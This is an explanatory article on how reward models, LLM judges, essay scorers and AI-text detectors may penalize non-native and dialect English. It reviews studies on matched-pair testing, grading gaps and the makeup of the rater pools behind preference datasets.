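# Bias against non-native and dialect English in AI feedback, reward models and AI-text detectors

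## How can rating and detection penalize a writer's English?

AI systems are biased against non-native and dialect English when they tend to treat a text worse because of its variety of English rather than its content. This bias can enter at two points. Companies train chatbots such as ChatGPT partly on judgments of which of two answers is better, and a bias in those judgments can pass into the chatbot. Schools, publishers and websites also run AI-text detectors, software that estimates whether a machine wrote a text, and a biased detector can label a person's own work as a machine's.

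Rating and detection both measure writing against standard English, the variety that schools teach and most published text uses. U.S. studies also use the terms Standard American English and White Mainstream English. Some writers depart from it because their first language (L1) is not English, and their English is called non-native or L2 English. Others depart from it because they write in a dialect, a rule-governed variety that a community speaks, such as African American English (AAE), Indian English or Singaporean English.

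### From one prompt to a trained chatbot

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot whether a landlord may keep the deposit after an early move-out. The model drafts two answers. Answer A explains that this depends on the lease and local law, and lists what to ask the landlord for. Answer B says yes without qualification and adds a line of sympathy. A rater, someone the developer or a contractor pays to compare answers, picks A. The prompt, the two answers and the choice make up one record of preference data.

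Such a record contains less information than it seems to. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) reproduces an early rating screen from Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, on which raters marked the strength of their preference on an eight-step scale with no option for a tie. The reward model's training still used only which answer the rater preferred. The record doesn't include the rater's reason, which might have been the law in answer A, its length or its grammar. The chosen answer may also be wrong, since the rater only had to prefer it to the other one on the screen.

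The developer then uses many thousands of these records to train a reward model, which takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs the score. The standard way to fit it is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952:

P(A chosen over B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B)

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers, and sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The further A's score lies above B's, the more likely a rater is to choose A. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. If the model already gives A a one-point lead, the correction is small when the rater chose A and nearly three times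 as large when the rater chose B. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on a family of reasoning models from the chip maker Nvidia, describes a reward model of this kind, built on a language model with 72 billion parameters and trained on human choices.

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Adding five points to both leaves the probability unchanged, so a score of 1.2 has no meaning by itself. Each comparison is between two answers to the same prompt, so training doesn't set a common zero point for scores across different prompts.

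A reward model's score represents whatever aspects of an answer the raters were using, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning. Suppose raters compare two answers with equal content and pick the one in standard English 60% of the time. The score gap that best fits those choices is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4 points, and the reward model may apply the same gap to answers that no rater has seen.

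In the last stage, the chatbot writes several answers to each of many prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the chatbot's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. If raters preferred one kind of answer 60:40, the chatbot can end up favoring it more strongly than they did, because training rewards higher scores rather than matching the raters' split. Developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the starting model, which limits this effect but doesn't remove it.

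Real training differs from this outline in some ways. Direct preference optimization skips the separate reward model and trains the chatbot directly on the pairs. For mathematics and code, developers also reward answers that pass an automatic check, so a rater's taste in English has less influence there.

### LLM judges and AI-text detectors

Language models now do part of the raters' work. An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to score one text or choose between two. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of how researchers use such judges across languages, attributes their spread to the flaws of older automatic measures, a belief that the judges' verdicts closely match people's, and the judges' speed and price. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs a dollar or more and a model's less than a cent. Human raters and LLM judges can work from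 nearly the same instructions. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which built reward models from a mix of human and machine labels, gave its LLM judges a slightly shortened version of the human raters' guideline, with up to eight labeled examples added at the end.

As a rule of thumb, Lambert describes human preference data as high in noise and low in bias, and machine-made preference data as the reverse. Human raters have different habits, and some of these cancel out across a large group. If one LLM judge is used instead of many people and it is biased against some kind of English, that bias is repeated across all its comparisons.

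An AI-text detector estimates how likely it is that a machine wrote a text, and a threshold turns the estimate into a label. Some detectors are classifiers that developers train on samples of human and machine writing. Others rely on perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model. To compute it, the model assigns a probability to each word given the words before it, and perplexity is e raised to the negative average of the natural logarithms of those probabilities. If every word had a probability of one in twenty, the perplexity would be 20. Machine text tends to be predictable to other language models, so these detectors treat low perplexity as a sign that a machine wrote the text. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) compares versions that measure perplexity with older models from the GPT-2 and GPT-Neo families.

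A detector can miss machine text (a false negative) or flag human text (a false positive). The false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it labels as machine-written. Overall accuracy does not reveal this rate. *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* (2025) notes that a detector with 85% accuracy makes errors on 15% of texts, and these may be of either kind. On a test set of 100 human and 100 machine texts, that is 30 errors, so the false positive rate could be anything from zero to 30%.

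Measuring a detector's false positive rate requires texts known to be written by people. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), for example, uses essays that applicants submitted before ChatGPT came out. Even then, a low overall rate can hide a high rate for one group. If a detector flags 10 of 1,000 human essays, its overall rate is 1%, but if all ten are among the 50 essays by L2 writers, the rate for those writers is 20%.

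### A dialect feature and a learner error

A rater or a detector may treat any departure from standard English as a mistake, but linguists do not. APiCS Online's *Value Only habitual function*, an entry in a database of language structures, gives this example from African American English (AAE): "She be telling people she eight." It means she is always telling people she is eight. The uninflected "be" marks a habit, and "she eight" leaves out "is".

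Both features follow rules. ORAAL's *AAL Linguistic Patterns*, an online guide to the dialect, explains that AAE speakers can drop "is" and "are" but not "am", so "I coming over" is ungrammatical in AAE. Merriam-Webster's *Invariant 'Be'* recounts a 1998 experiment on the habitual "be". Janice Jackson, then a doctoral student in Massachusetts, showed children of about five and six a picture of the *Sesame Street* character Elmo eating cookies and another of Cookie Monster sick in bed with none. The AAE-speaking children pointed to Cookie Monster, who habitually eats cookies, when she asked who "be eating" cookies, and to Elmo when she asked who "is eating" them. Children who spoke only standard English pointed to Elmo for the "be" question too.

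Marian's *‘I am agree’ vs. ‘I am of agreement’ vs. ‘I agree’* traces "I am agree with you", a common error among speakers of Romance languages, to phrases such as the Spanish *estoy de acuerdo*, literally "I am of agreement". The writer was trying to say "I agree with you" but carried over some Spanish grammar. Learner errors like this are also regular. Cambridge University Press' *Common English Errors* (2020) lists verb mix-ups typical of Spanish speakers, such as "do the wrong choice" for "make the wrong choice". So regularity alone does not separate a dialect feature from an error. The difference is that AAE speakers share a norm under which their sentence is correct, whereas the Spanish speaker would accept the correction.

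The line between dialect and L2 English is not always clear. Many speakers of Indian English have another first language but belong to a community with its own English conventions, and linguists disagree about where a learner's error ends and a new convention begins. L2 English can also be free of errors and still differ from native English, as when a fluent L2 writer chooses different words than a native writer would.

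### Five meanings of "penalize"

A complaint that AI "penalizes" someone's English can refer to five things, each of which needs its own test.

The simplest penalty is a lower score for the same content. A tester rewrites answer A about the deposit in AAE or in the English of an intermediate learner, without changing the advice, and has the same judge score both versions. If the average score falls over many such texts, the judge has marked down the English. Researchers often report the fall as an effect size (d), the average difference divided by the spread of the scores, so that they can compare reward models with different scales. An effect size of about 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

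A reward model can also become less accurate at ranking answers written in that English. To measure this, the tester converts the prompt and both answers into it, then counts how often the reward model still gives the higher score to the answer that raters chose. This fault is separate from giving the English lower scores. In the Bradley–Terry formula, the ranking depends only on the difference r_A − r_B, so a model that takes one point off both answers still ranks them the same way. A different model might give dialect answers the same average score as standard ones and still fail to tell good advice from bad.

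A reward model can also steer replies toward standard English, whatever dialect the user wrote in. To test for this steering, researchers can give the model a prompt in African American English (AAE) and compare its scores for an AAE reply and a standard English reply with the same content. If the standard English reply regularly scores higher, training will push the chatbot to answer AAE prompts in standard English. Some users may want that, but the scores can't show whether they do.

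*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) separately tests the same 17 reward models for faults in score, ranking and steering, so readers can see whether a model with one fault also has the others.

AI-text detectors penalize writers when they wrongly label their work as machine-written. This can affect one group more than another even without any preference between varieties of English, because a detector may respond to predictable wording that is more common in that group's writing. Researchers can test for this by comparing false positive rates between groups of writers on texts known to be written by people.

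The fifth meaning concerns people more than texts. Developers may hire few raters who write a dialect or L2 English, or may hire them but pool their choices with those of a majority that outweighs them. Suppose 90 of 100 raters prefer answer A and the ten who prefer B all speak the same dialect. A single reward model that fits those choices scores A about 2.2 points higher than B, and training then moves the chatbot toward A for everybody, including speakers of that dialect. Detecting this requires records of who the raters were and how their choices differed, because comparing texts cannot reveal it.

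### Matched pairs

Tests that compare texts usually use matched pairs, which are two texts with the same content that differ only in the variety or fluency of the language. Pairing controls for other differences, such as topic, length and schooling, that could produce a gap in scores between ordinary essays by L2 students and native speakers.

How the second text in a pair is produced affects how much the result can be trusted. Mire and colleagues used 2,365 pairs of AAE texts, mostly from Twitter, and standard versions written by people. For their main tests, they instead converted standard prompts and answers into AAE by applying ten grammar rules, then ten rules that respell words to match pronunciation. They first removed examples with programming code, because a translated command no longer runs and a low score might reflect the broken code.

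In *Trans-EnV*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rewrite text, with separate procedures for dialects and L2 English. For each dialect, they took the most established features from an atlas compiled by 84 linguists. The model checked whether each feature could apply to a sentence and, if so, applied it. A second model rejected the change if it altered the meaning. For L2 English, they first replaced words above the learner's level, then removed grammar the learner would not yet have mastered and added errors typical of a particular first language. The procedures produced 18 dialects and 20 L2 varieties, which covered ten first languages at two skill levels each.

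All such conversions assume, as Mire and colleagues openly state, that the answer raters preferred in standard English is still the better one after translation. Naturalness is a more troubling problem. Linguistics students who speak AAE checked the respelling rules and rated the output 4.69 out of 5 for keeping the meaning but only 3.01 for sounding natural. A reward model that gives such text a lower score may therefore be reacting partly to odd writing and only partly to AAE. The human-written pairs don't have this problem, but they came without prompts, so the reward models had to score them as answers to an empty prompt, and nobody knows exactly how that affects the scores.

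## Do people and LLM judges mark down non-native English?

People tend to think less of a writer whose message contains language errors. Researchers documented this in emails years before developers began paying raters to compare chatbot answers, and they have two main explanations for it.

### Stereotypes and ease of reading

Research on language attitudes studies how people judge speakers by the way they speak. Most of these judgments concern status (traits such as intelligence and competence) and solidarity (warmth and friendliness). Listeners usually rate people with foreign accents lower on both, especially status. *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese* (Orita, Ogawa and Kawahara, 2026) describes two ways this can happen.

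One explanation is stereotyping, in which a listener recognizes the speaker as a member of some group, such as recent immigrants, and applies beliefs about that group to the speaker. The other is the fluency principle, which holds that listeners judge a person more negatively when that person's speech is harder to process. "Fluency" here means the listener's ease, not the speaker's skill.

Stereotypes and reading effort can both lower ratings at once, but they predict different results. If stereotypes cause the penalty, a reader who learns that a writer is foreign may mark down even flawless prose, and writers from groups with worse reputations should be marked down more. If effort causes it, flawless prose should not be penalized, and the penalty should grow as the text gets harder to read. For preference data, effort seems the more likely cause, because awkward sentences are still hard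 to read, while raters have little reason to apply stereotypes about foreigners when they know that a machine wrote both answers.

There is less evidence about writing than about speech. In an experiment by Vignovic and Thompson (2010), which Orita and colleagues summarize, people who received an email with spelling and grammar errors judged its sender less intelligent, less conscientious and less trustworthy, even though the content was the same. Studies by Hendriks (2010) and Economidou-Kogetsidis (2016) found that readers also judge emails by L2 English learners more harshly than emails by native speakers. But few such studies gave readers L1 and L2 texts with the same content. When a learner writes "I want that you give me more time", the reader may be reacting to the blunt request or to the clumsy wording.

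### Japanese emails rated by people and models

Orita and colleagues avoided this problem by using matched pairs, although in Japanese rather than English. Each pair consisted of an email by a learner of Japanese and a native speaker's rewrite of it. The learners were requesting a recommendation letter or a deadline extension, or declining a request. Their first languages were English, Chinese, French, Korean and Spanish.

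The human raters were 1,536 native speakers of Japanese who remained after the researchers excluded irregular submissions and 93 people who failed a question about the email's topic. Each rater read one email, with no information about its writer, and rated nine statements on a five-point scale. Three statements concerned status (the writer is intelligent, competent, educated), three solidarity (approachable, trustworthy, considerate) and three fluency (fluent, clear, precise).

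The learners' emails scored 1.11 points lower for fluency, 0.57 lower for status and 0.49 lower for solidarity. The fluency gap is the least troubling, since learners usually are less fluent than native speakers and the raters may just have been describing the emails. The status and solidarity gaps are harder to defend, because readers judged the learners to be less intelligent and less considerate than native writers who had made the same request. The status gap was not significantly larger than the solidarity gap (p = 0.23).

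Orita and colleagues interpret these results as extending the fluency principle to writing, because ratings of language fell most and ratings of status fell about half as much. This is reasonable, but the raters did no task that measured how hard the emails were to process, and raters who recognized that a writer was foreign and applied a stereotype could have produced the same pattern. The native rewriters may also have made the emails a little more polite, which would explain some of the solidarity gap.

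Six language models then rated 145 complete pairs on the same nine statements. Four are commercial models. GPT-5.4, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are multilingual, and PLaMo Prime 2.1 specializes in Japanese. The other two, Llama 3.1 8B and its Japanese adaptation Swallow 8B, are small open models. All six gave the learners lower scores on all three dimensions, and all but Swallow had the largest gap for fluency and the smallest for solidarity. GPT-5.4's gaps were 0.95 for fluency and 0.62 for status, so its status penalty was slightly larger than the human raters'. The two small models had the smallest gaps.

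All the models had a smaller solidarity gap than people did, with PLaMo's 0.38 the closest to the human 0.49. A learner's first language significantly affected the models' ratings in 17 of the 18 combinations of model and dimension, but it did not significantly affect the human ratings. Orita and colleagues suggest that the models respond to details of the text, while people respond more to the fact that the writer is an outsider. However, each email had only four or five human raters, whose ratings varied, whereas the researchers set the models to give the same rating every time. That alone would make small differences between learner groups easier to detect in the models.

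The models also wrote a short overall impression of each email. They mentioned the writer's competence in at most 11% of these impressions, even though they scored learners clearly lower on competence and intelligence. A developer who checks an LLM judge by reading its explanations could easily miss such a penalty.

All of this evidence concerns Japanese, so it makes a similar penalty in English more plausible but does not measure one. The raters were also judging a person, whereas raters of chatbot answers judge a text.

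### AAE and labels for offensive language

The best-known evidence on how human raters treat English dialects comes from labels for offensive language. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) examined several widely used datasets in which people had labeled posts for toxicity. Posts with markers of African American English (AAE) tended to have higher toxicity ratings. Classifiers trained on these labels learned the pattern and were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in AAE or its author identified as African American.

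That correlation doesn't prove that the raters were wrong, because the posts differed in content as well as dialect. An experiment by Sap and colleagues gives more direct evidence. Raters were significantly less likely to call the same tweet offensive when they were made explicitly aware that it was in AAE. Most likely, raters had been reading AAE by the norms of standard English, under which some ordinary AAE expressions sound rude. Some raters may instead have become reluctant to criticize a Black writer. Either way, pointing out the dialect made raters more lenient, which is the opposite of what a simple stereotype account predicts.

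### LLM judges and L2 English essays

*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* describes an early test in English in which LLM judges such as GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time. A judge could agree with people that often and still mark down non-native writing, because the people might mark it down too, or the test might include too few non-native texts to reveal the bias.

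Most tests on L2 English concern student work. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) report the clearest penalty in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*. They wrote correct answers to 60 questions, 20 each in mathematics, Python programming and essay writing, then made three more versions of each answer: one with grammar errors, one in informal language and one in phrasing typical of non-native speakers. Two open models, LLaMA 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, graded all the answers from 1 to 10, with instructions to ignore grammar, spelling, writing style and non-standard English.

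The models marked the essays down anyway. On average, LLaMA deducted 1.35 points for non-native phrasing, 0.60 for grammar errors and 1.90 for informal language. Qwen deducted 0.90, 0.30 and 1.20 respectively. In programming no penalty was statistically significant, and in mathematics the only significant one was Qwen's 0.40-point deduction for non-native phrasing.

For the essays with non-native phrasing, Jadhav and colleagues report very large effect sizes of 2.30 and 2.92. These match the average loss divided by the spread of the losses, not by the spread of the scores, so they mainly reflect how consistent the penalty was. Qwen's figures work out to a small deduction of exactly one point on 18 of the 20 essays and no deduction on the other two.

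The experiment has other weaknesses. The researchers wrote the non-native versions themselves, and there were only 20 essays of each kind. One of their examples, "We subtract 5 from both the sides: 2x is becoming 8", resembles ordinary Indian English, so part of the penalty may be for using a dialect. Wording also matters more in an essay than in an equation, and some of the rewriting may have made the arguments less clear.

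*Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) used real L2 writing on a much larger scale. It scored 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, with 1,100 by speakers of each of 11 first languages. The scoring model was Gemma-3-27B, an open model further trained on 480 human-scored essays. Human examiners had already placed each test essay in a low, medium or high band.

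Within every band, the model gave higher scores to speakers of German, French, Italian and Spanish than to speakers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean. On a scale from 0 to 5, the gap was 0.21 points among low-band essays, 0.33 among medium ones and 0.30 among high ones. Of the essays that examiners had rated low, the model moved 52% of those by the European group into a higher band, compared with 34% of those by the East Asian group.

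Some of this gap may reflect real differences in writing quality, even though examiners had put these essays in the same band, because each band covers a wide range of scores. Examiners rated 61% of German speakers' essays high and only 17% of Japanese speakers', and a group with more strong writers will usually have stronger writers within each band too. The public data do not include the examiners' exact scores, so Gayed could not tell how much of the gap was deserved. He did find evidence against one explanation, that the model gave higher scores to speakers of the languages most common in its training essays. Korean and Spanish speakers had written similar numbers of those essays, 56 and 52, yet the model scored Korean speakers below the average for their band and Spanish speakers above it. All the essays are by L2 writers, so the study can't show how the model would score native speakers.

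Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, compared how GPT-4o scored native and non-native writers. They used about 5,600 essays by U.S. school students, of which about 560 were by non-native speakers. The model scored each essay from 1 to 6 and, in a separate session, predicted whether the writer was a native speaker. When the prediction was correct, the model's scores differed from the human scores by about 0.21 points more for non-native writers than for native ones. When the prediction was wrong, this gap between the two groups almost disappeared.

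This suggests that essays with recognizable signs of L2 English are harder for the model to score correctly. It does not show that the model scores them too low, because this measure treats overly generous and overly harsh scores the same. The model's guess about whether a writer was native can't have caused the errors, since the model guessed in a different session. More likely, the same features of the writing affected both. The model guessed correctly about 82% of the time, but always guessing "native" would have been correct about 90% of the time.

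### Scorers that add little or no penalty

Other studies found no bias. Yang and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Yancey and colleagues in which GPT-4's bias in rating short essays by L2 writers did not vary significantly with the writers' first language. *Artificial Intelligence Bias on English Language Learners in Automatic Scoring* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test comparing students still learning English with other students. It used short written answers from California's eighth-grade science test, each with a human score of 0, 1 or 2. Schools had classed about 15% of the students as English-language learners (ELLs).

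The scorer was BERT, an older and much smaller language model that learns to predict scores from examples rather than following a grading prompt as an LLM judge does. For each science question, Guo and colleagues trained four versions of BERT on the same number of answers: one on answers from ELLs only, one on answers from other students only, one on the natural mix of both, and one on an equal mix. They then compared the gap between ELLs' and other students' scores when the model graded with the gap when humans graded.

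None of the versions had a gap significantly different from the human one on questions with about 30,000 or about 1,000 answers from English language learners, but two did on questions with only about 200.

| Source of the scores (about 200 ELL answers per question) | Median accuracy | Median points by which ELLs trailed |
|---|---|---|
| Human scorers | – | 0.49 |
| Model trained on the natural mix | 76% | 0.47 |
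| Model trained on an equal mix | 76% | 0.37 |
| Model trained on non-ELL answers | 74% | 0.43 |
| Model trained on ELL answers | 54% | 0.14 |

The two significant differences were for the models trained on the equal mix and on ELL answers alone, and in both the gap was narrower than the human gap. So even with little data, these models did not mark ELLs down more than people had. But the gap may have narrowed because the models scored inaccurately. The model trained only on ELL answers was right little more than half the time, and that many errors will obscure a real difference between groups.

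This result does not rule out bias, for two reasons. Guo and colleagues measured accuracy over all students together, so a model could make more errors on ELLs without their results showing it. They also treated the gap in the human scores as correct. If the human scorers were marking down good science in poor English, a model that copied them exactly would pass the test. A 2024 study by Wilson and Huang, which Guo and colleagues cite, found that a system for scoring writing tests was no more biased against ELLs than the human scorers were, but reproduced their biases.

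*Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) also reports an LLM-based scorer that was little affected by language. It was built to judge what an answer contains rather than how well the student writes, and spelling errors had no noticeable effect on its scores until more than 30% of the characters were wrong. Misspelled words are only one part of L2 English, though, and this result may not hold for unusual grammar or word choice.

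Much of the disagreement between these studies arises because the models scored different kinds of work. A science answer, an equation or a program contains something specific that a scorer can look for, and poor English rarely hides it. Essays are often graded partly on language, and a model may keep grading the language even when told to ignore it.

The studies also used different standards of fairness. Jadhav and colleagues compared two versions of the same answer, so any drop in score counted as a penalty. Guo and colleagues compared the model with human scorers, so a gap between groups counted only if it differed from the gap in the human scores. A model trained on thousands of human scores will tend to reproduce the human standard, fair or not, while a model with only a prompt relies on whatever it already associates with good writing. A trained model that reproduced a human penalty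 could pass Guo and colleagues' test and fail Jadhav and colleagues'.

Neither group scored chatbot answers. The essay results are probably the better guide for open-ended answers, because advice to a tenant about a deposit, for example, is closer to an essay than to an equation.

### Feedback for students with an ELL label

An LLM can also treat writers differently in its comments. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) had two OpenAI models and two Meta models comment on 600 persuasive essays by eighth graders. The models commented on each essay once with no information about the student and once after a sentence saying that the student was designated an English language learner.

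With that sentence in the prompt, the comments used words such as "spelling", "vocabulary", "verb" and "tense" more often, and words such as "evidence", "argument" and "reasoning" less often. The share of the 20 words most typical of the ELL feedback rose from 4.9% to 8.7%, not counting common function words and words about the essay topic. The essays, including their errors, were identical in both conditions, so the models were responding to the label, much as the stereotype account predicts for people. A sentence saying that the student was Hispanic had a similar effect, although it said nothing about the student's English.

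A teacher might reasonably give a language learner more help with language, but this help replaced comments on the student's ideas, and the label led to it whether or not the essay needed it. Tan and colleagues tested the effect of a label rather than of L2 writing. They found that the label's effect was often about ten times that of the students' actual characteristics, so an unlabeled essay by a language learner may get much the same feedback as anyone else's.

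### LLM judges and dialects

*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) adapted a method that Hofmann and colleagues used to study dialect prejudice in language models. It used 2,019 tweets in AAE, each paired with a standard English version that a crowd worker wrote. DeepSeek-V3, LLaMA-3.1-8B and GPT-4o-mini rated every tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, including intelligence, politeness, articulation and laziness.

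When the models rated one tweet at a time, they favored the standard version on nearly every trait. Most of the effects were small to moderate, with articulation among the largest at about 0.6 to 0.7. The gaps generally grew when the models saw both versions together, and DeepSeek-V3's effect sizes rose by about 52% on average. The gaps did not grow in every case, and some other versions of LLaMA showed weaker effects in the side-by-side test than LLaMA-3.1-8B did.

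LLM judges often choose between two answers, so tests that score texts one at a time may understate their bias. How much this affects preference data depends on how often a judge sees AAE and standard English in the same pair, which may be rare if chatbots write both answers. The ratings also don't measure an answer's quality. Low ratings for "articulation" are easier to excuse than low ratings for intelligence, because articulation is closer to a measure of the language itself, and a model that rates AAE low on it may still recognize good advice in AAE.

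Kondapally and colleagues also tried telling the models which dialect each tweet was in. In side-by-side comparisons, this widened the gaps for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini. With single tweets, it narrowed them somewhat for DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3.1-8B. In Sap and colleagues' experiment, human raters were more lenient when they knew the dialect. Although those raters judged offensiveness and the models judged traits, a developer can't assume that an instruction that works on people will work on an LLM judge.

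Models are more biased against some dialects than others. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) tested which housing-related adjectives ten models associated with a text. The models linked both AAE and Nigerian Pidgin to more negative adjectives than standard American English with the same meaning. In some contexts, this pattern reversed for Standard Nigerian English, which has more prestige within Nigeria than Pidgin. This suggests that the models don't simply penalize every departure from American English.

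The evidence on Indian English is weaker. In *Invisible Filters*, Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash score transcripts of practice job interviews, 100 from India and 100 from residents of the UK and Ireland. The Indian transcripts scored lower on all four measures, including how hireable the speaker seemed. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for sentence length, vocabulary and readability. Changing the names in the Indian transcripts to suggest a different gender, caste or region made no significant difference.

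However, the two groups of speakers also differed in age and student status. The Indian speakers were all students between 18 and 23, while half of the other group were 30 or older and about a third were not students. Older candidates have more experience to talk about, and that alone could raise their scores. The transcripts came from a speech recognition system, which may have made more mistakes with Indian accents. Rao and colleagues don't break down the Indian speakers' first languages, so even if the models gave them lower scores because of their English, we couldn't tell whether the models were penalizing a dialect or L2 English.

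### Does a preference for predictable text explain the bias?

Something like the fluency principle may apply to language models, since earlier research found that LLM judges tend to give higher scores to predictable (low-perplexity) text. If that fully explains the bias, a judge's scores reflect how closely a text resembles what was most common in its training data, rather than a specific bias against non-native writers or other languages.

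Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, tested this idea on different languages. They took multiple-choice exam questions in English and 14 other languages and asked LLM judges to choose between a right answer and a wrong one. In some tests, one answer was in English and the other was not. When the question was in English, the judges mostly favored the English answer, regardless of which was correct, even though the prompt included an instruction not to consider the language of the answers.

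The researchers then measured the correlation between how strongly each judge preferred one answer and how much the two answers differed in perplexity. For one judge, M-Prometheus-14B, it was only about −0.3 to −0.4. Squaring those figures shows that perplexity accounted for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation in the judge's preferences. Even among pairs with the same difference in perplexity, the judge leaned more toward an English answer when the other was in Chinese. Adding the answers' languages to the statistical model improved its predictions, especially for languages with little training data, such as Yoruba.

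So perplexity explains only part of the judges' language bias, though it may explain more than these figures suggest. The researchers had to rewrite each answer in the judge's own style before measuring its perplexity, and they acknowledge that errors in the rewriting could make perplexity seem less important than it is.

The evidence also conflicts on which languages benefit. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026), eight LLM judges and reward models scored the same content in several languages. Hindi and Hebrew received some of the highest scores and Western European languages some of the lowest, and the reward models scored English lowest of all. The models in this study scored texts one at a time, whereas the judges in *Fairness or Fluency?* chose between two. This difference can't fully explain the conflict, because Zhou and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which judges scored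 texts one at a time and still gave lower scores to languages with less training data.

A bias between languages may not carry over to varieties of English. A preference for predictable text could help or hurt L2 writers. An error such as "I am agree" makes a sentence less predictable, but a learner who relies on common words and simple sentences may write more predictably than a native speaker. Neither Jadhav and colleagues nor Gayed measured the perplexity of the essays in their tests, so their results don't show how much of the penalty on L2 essays perplexity could explain.

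## Whose choices enter preference data, and whose are outvoted?

A rater who speaks AAE, or who learned English as a second language, may judge an answer's English differently from a rater who grew up with the standard variety. If so, the mix of raters affects which English a reward model scores higher. Developers publish little about that mix, and what they have published doesn't show that they simply exclude non-native speakers.

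### The early raters

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe the raters for InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that came before ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. In a voluntary survey with 19 respondents, 22% gave their nationality as Filipino, 22% as Bangladeshi and 17% as American. These percentages fit 18 answers: four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans and one person from each of seven other countries. Fourteen of the 18 came from countries where most people have a first language other than English.

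Most respondents were therefore probably non-native speakers, although the survey had no question about first languages and covered less than half the team. Some of these raters may also speak a dialect, since Philippine English has its own conventions.

The raters followed written instructions from OpenAI and asked the researchers about difficult cases in a shared chat room. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that InstructGPT reflects the researchers' preferences as well as the raters'. In the instructions for the final tests of the model, the first example of being helpful was writing in "clear language". Another was answering the question users "meant to ask, even if they mis-asked it", which should favor people who write imperfect English.

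Most other early projects relied on American or British raters. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) compares five of these projects, including InstructGPT. In one of Anthropic's projects, 28 people, all living in the United States, supplied more than 80% of the feedback. Another used only UK residents. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), which reports on an earlier OpenAI project, describes its raters as varied but "more likely to be White and American".

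Less information is available about the raters for later commercial models. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers choose their models' values and training data, found no further information on raters for GPT-4 and the work that followed it. The best evidence now comes from datasets researchers have made public.

### Raters in the public datasets

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset that Nvidia released partly because companies disclose so little about their own. About 1,000 raters took part through Scale AI, all based in the United States and fluent in English. Its predecessor, *HelpSteer* (2023), had about 200 raters. The final *HelpSteer2* dataset contains 21,362 answers to 10,681 prompts, with each answer scored for helpfulness and four other qualities.

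A rule that raters must live in the United States excludes most speakers of Indian or Singaporean English, but not AAE speakers or immigrants who learned English as a second language. "Fluent" and "US-based" could describe anyone in the latter two groups, so readers can't tell from those labels how many of them took part.

The raters weren't expected to know other languages, so Wang and colleagues used software to find and remove non-English prompts. Such software sometimes mistakes English for another language. When Ouyang and colleagues ran a similar tool on their own data, it labeled about 96% of prompts as English, but they estimated that the true share might be 99% or more. If unusual spelling or grammar causes some of these mistakes, this kind of filter would remove a larger share of prompts by dialect and L2 writers than by others, but neither project measured this.

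MultiPref is a dataset of about 10,000 pairs of answers, each judged by four people. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Diverging Preferences* that the dataset's 189 raters came from Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies. The raters had to be fluent in English, and the project recorded whether they had a degree, as a sign of expertise.

Requiring raters on Prolific to be fluent in English tends to select mostly British and American raters, because most of the site's fluent English speakers live in those two countries. When Kirk and colleagues recruited there in late 2023, they counted 111,572 fluent English speakers in the countries available to them, and 68% were in the United States or the United Kingdom. South Africa had about 7,000. To get a wider range of participants for their dataset, PRISM, they had to run separate studies in different countries and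 limit the number of places in each.

PRISM has 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries and living in 38. They wrote their own prompts, received answers from up to four of 21 language models, and rated each answer on a scale from 1 to 100. About 59% described themselves as native English speakers, 27% as fluent, 11% as advanced and 3% as intermediate or basic, even though Prolific had screened everyone for fluency. PRISM is unusually informative about L2 speakers because they make up about four in ten of its participants.

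PRISM is much less informative about dialects. Kirk and colleagues expect that the participants used many forms of English but have no information on which ones. Only nine participants were born in India and seven in the Philippines, compared with 630 in the United States or the United Kingdom. *PLURAL* (2026), which introduces a newer dataset on values in different countries, criticizes PRISM for leaning heavily toward the West.

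| Dataset | Raters | Recruitment | What is known about their English | Raters per comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | About 40 | Upwork and Scale AI, mostly in the US and Southeast Asia | Only nationality, for about 18 people | Usually 1 |
| HelpSteer2 | About 1,000 | Scale AI, US only | Fluent | 3 kept, from up to 5 |
| MultiPref | 189 | Prolific | Fluent | 4 |
| PRISM | 1,500 | Prolific, 38 countries | 59% native, 41% non-native | 1 |

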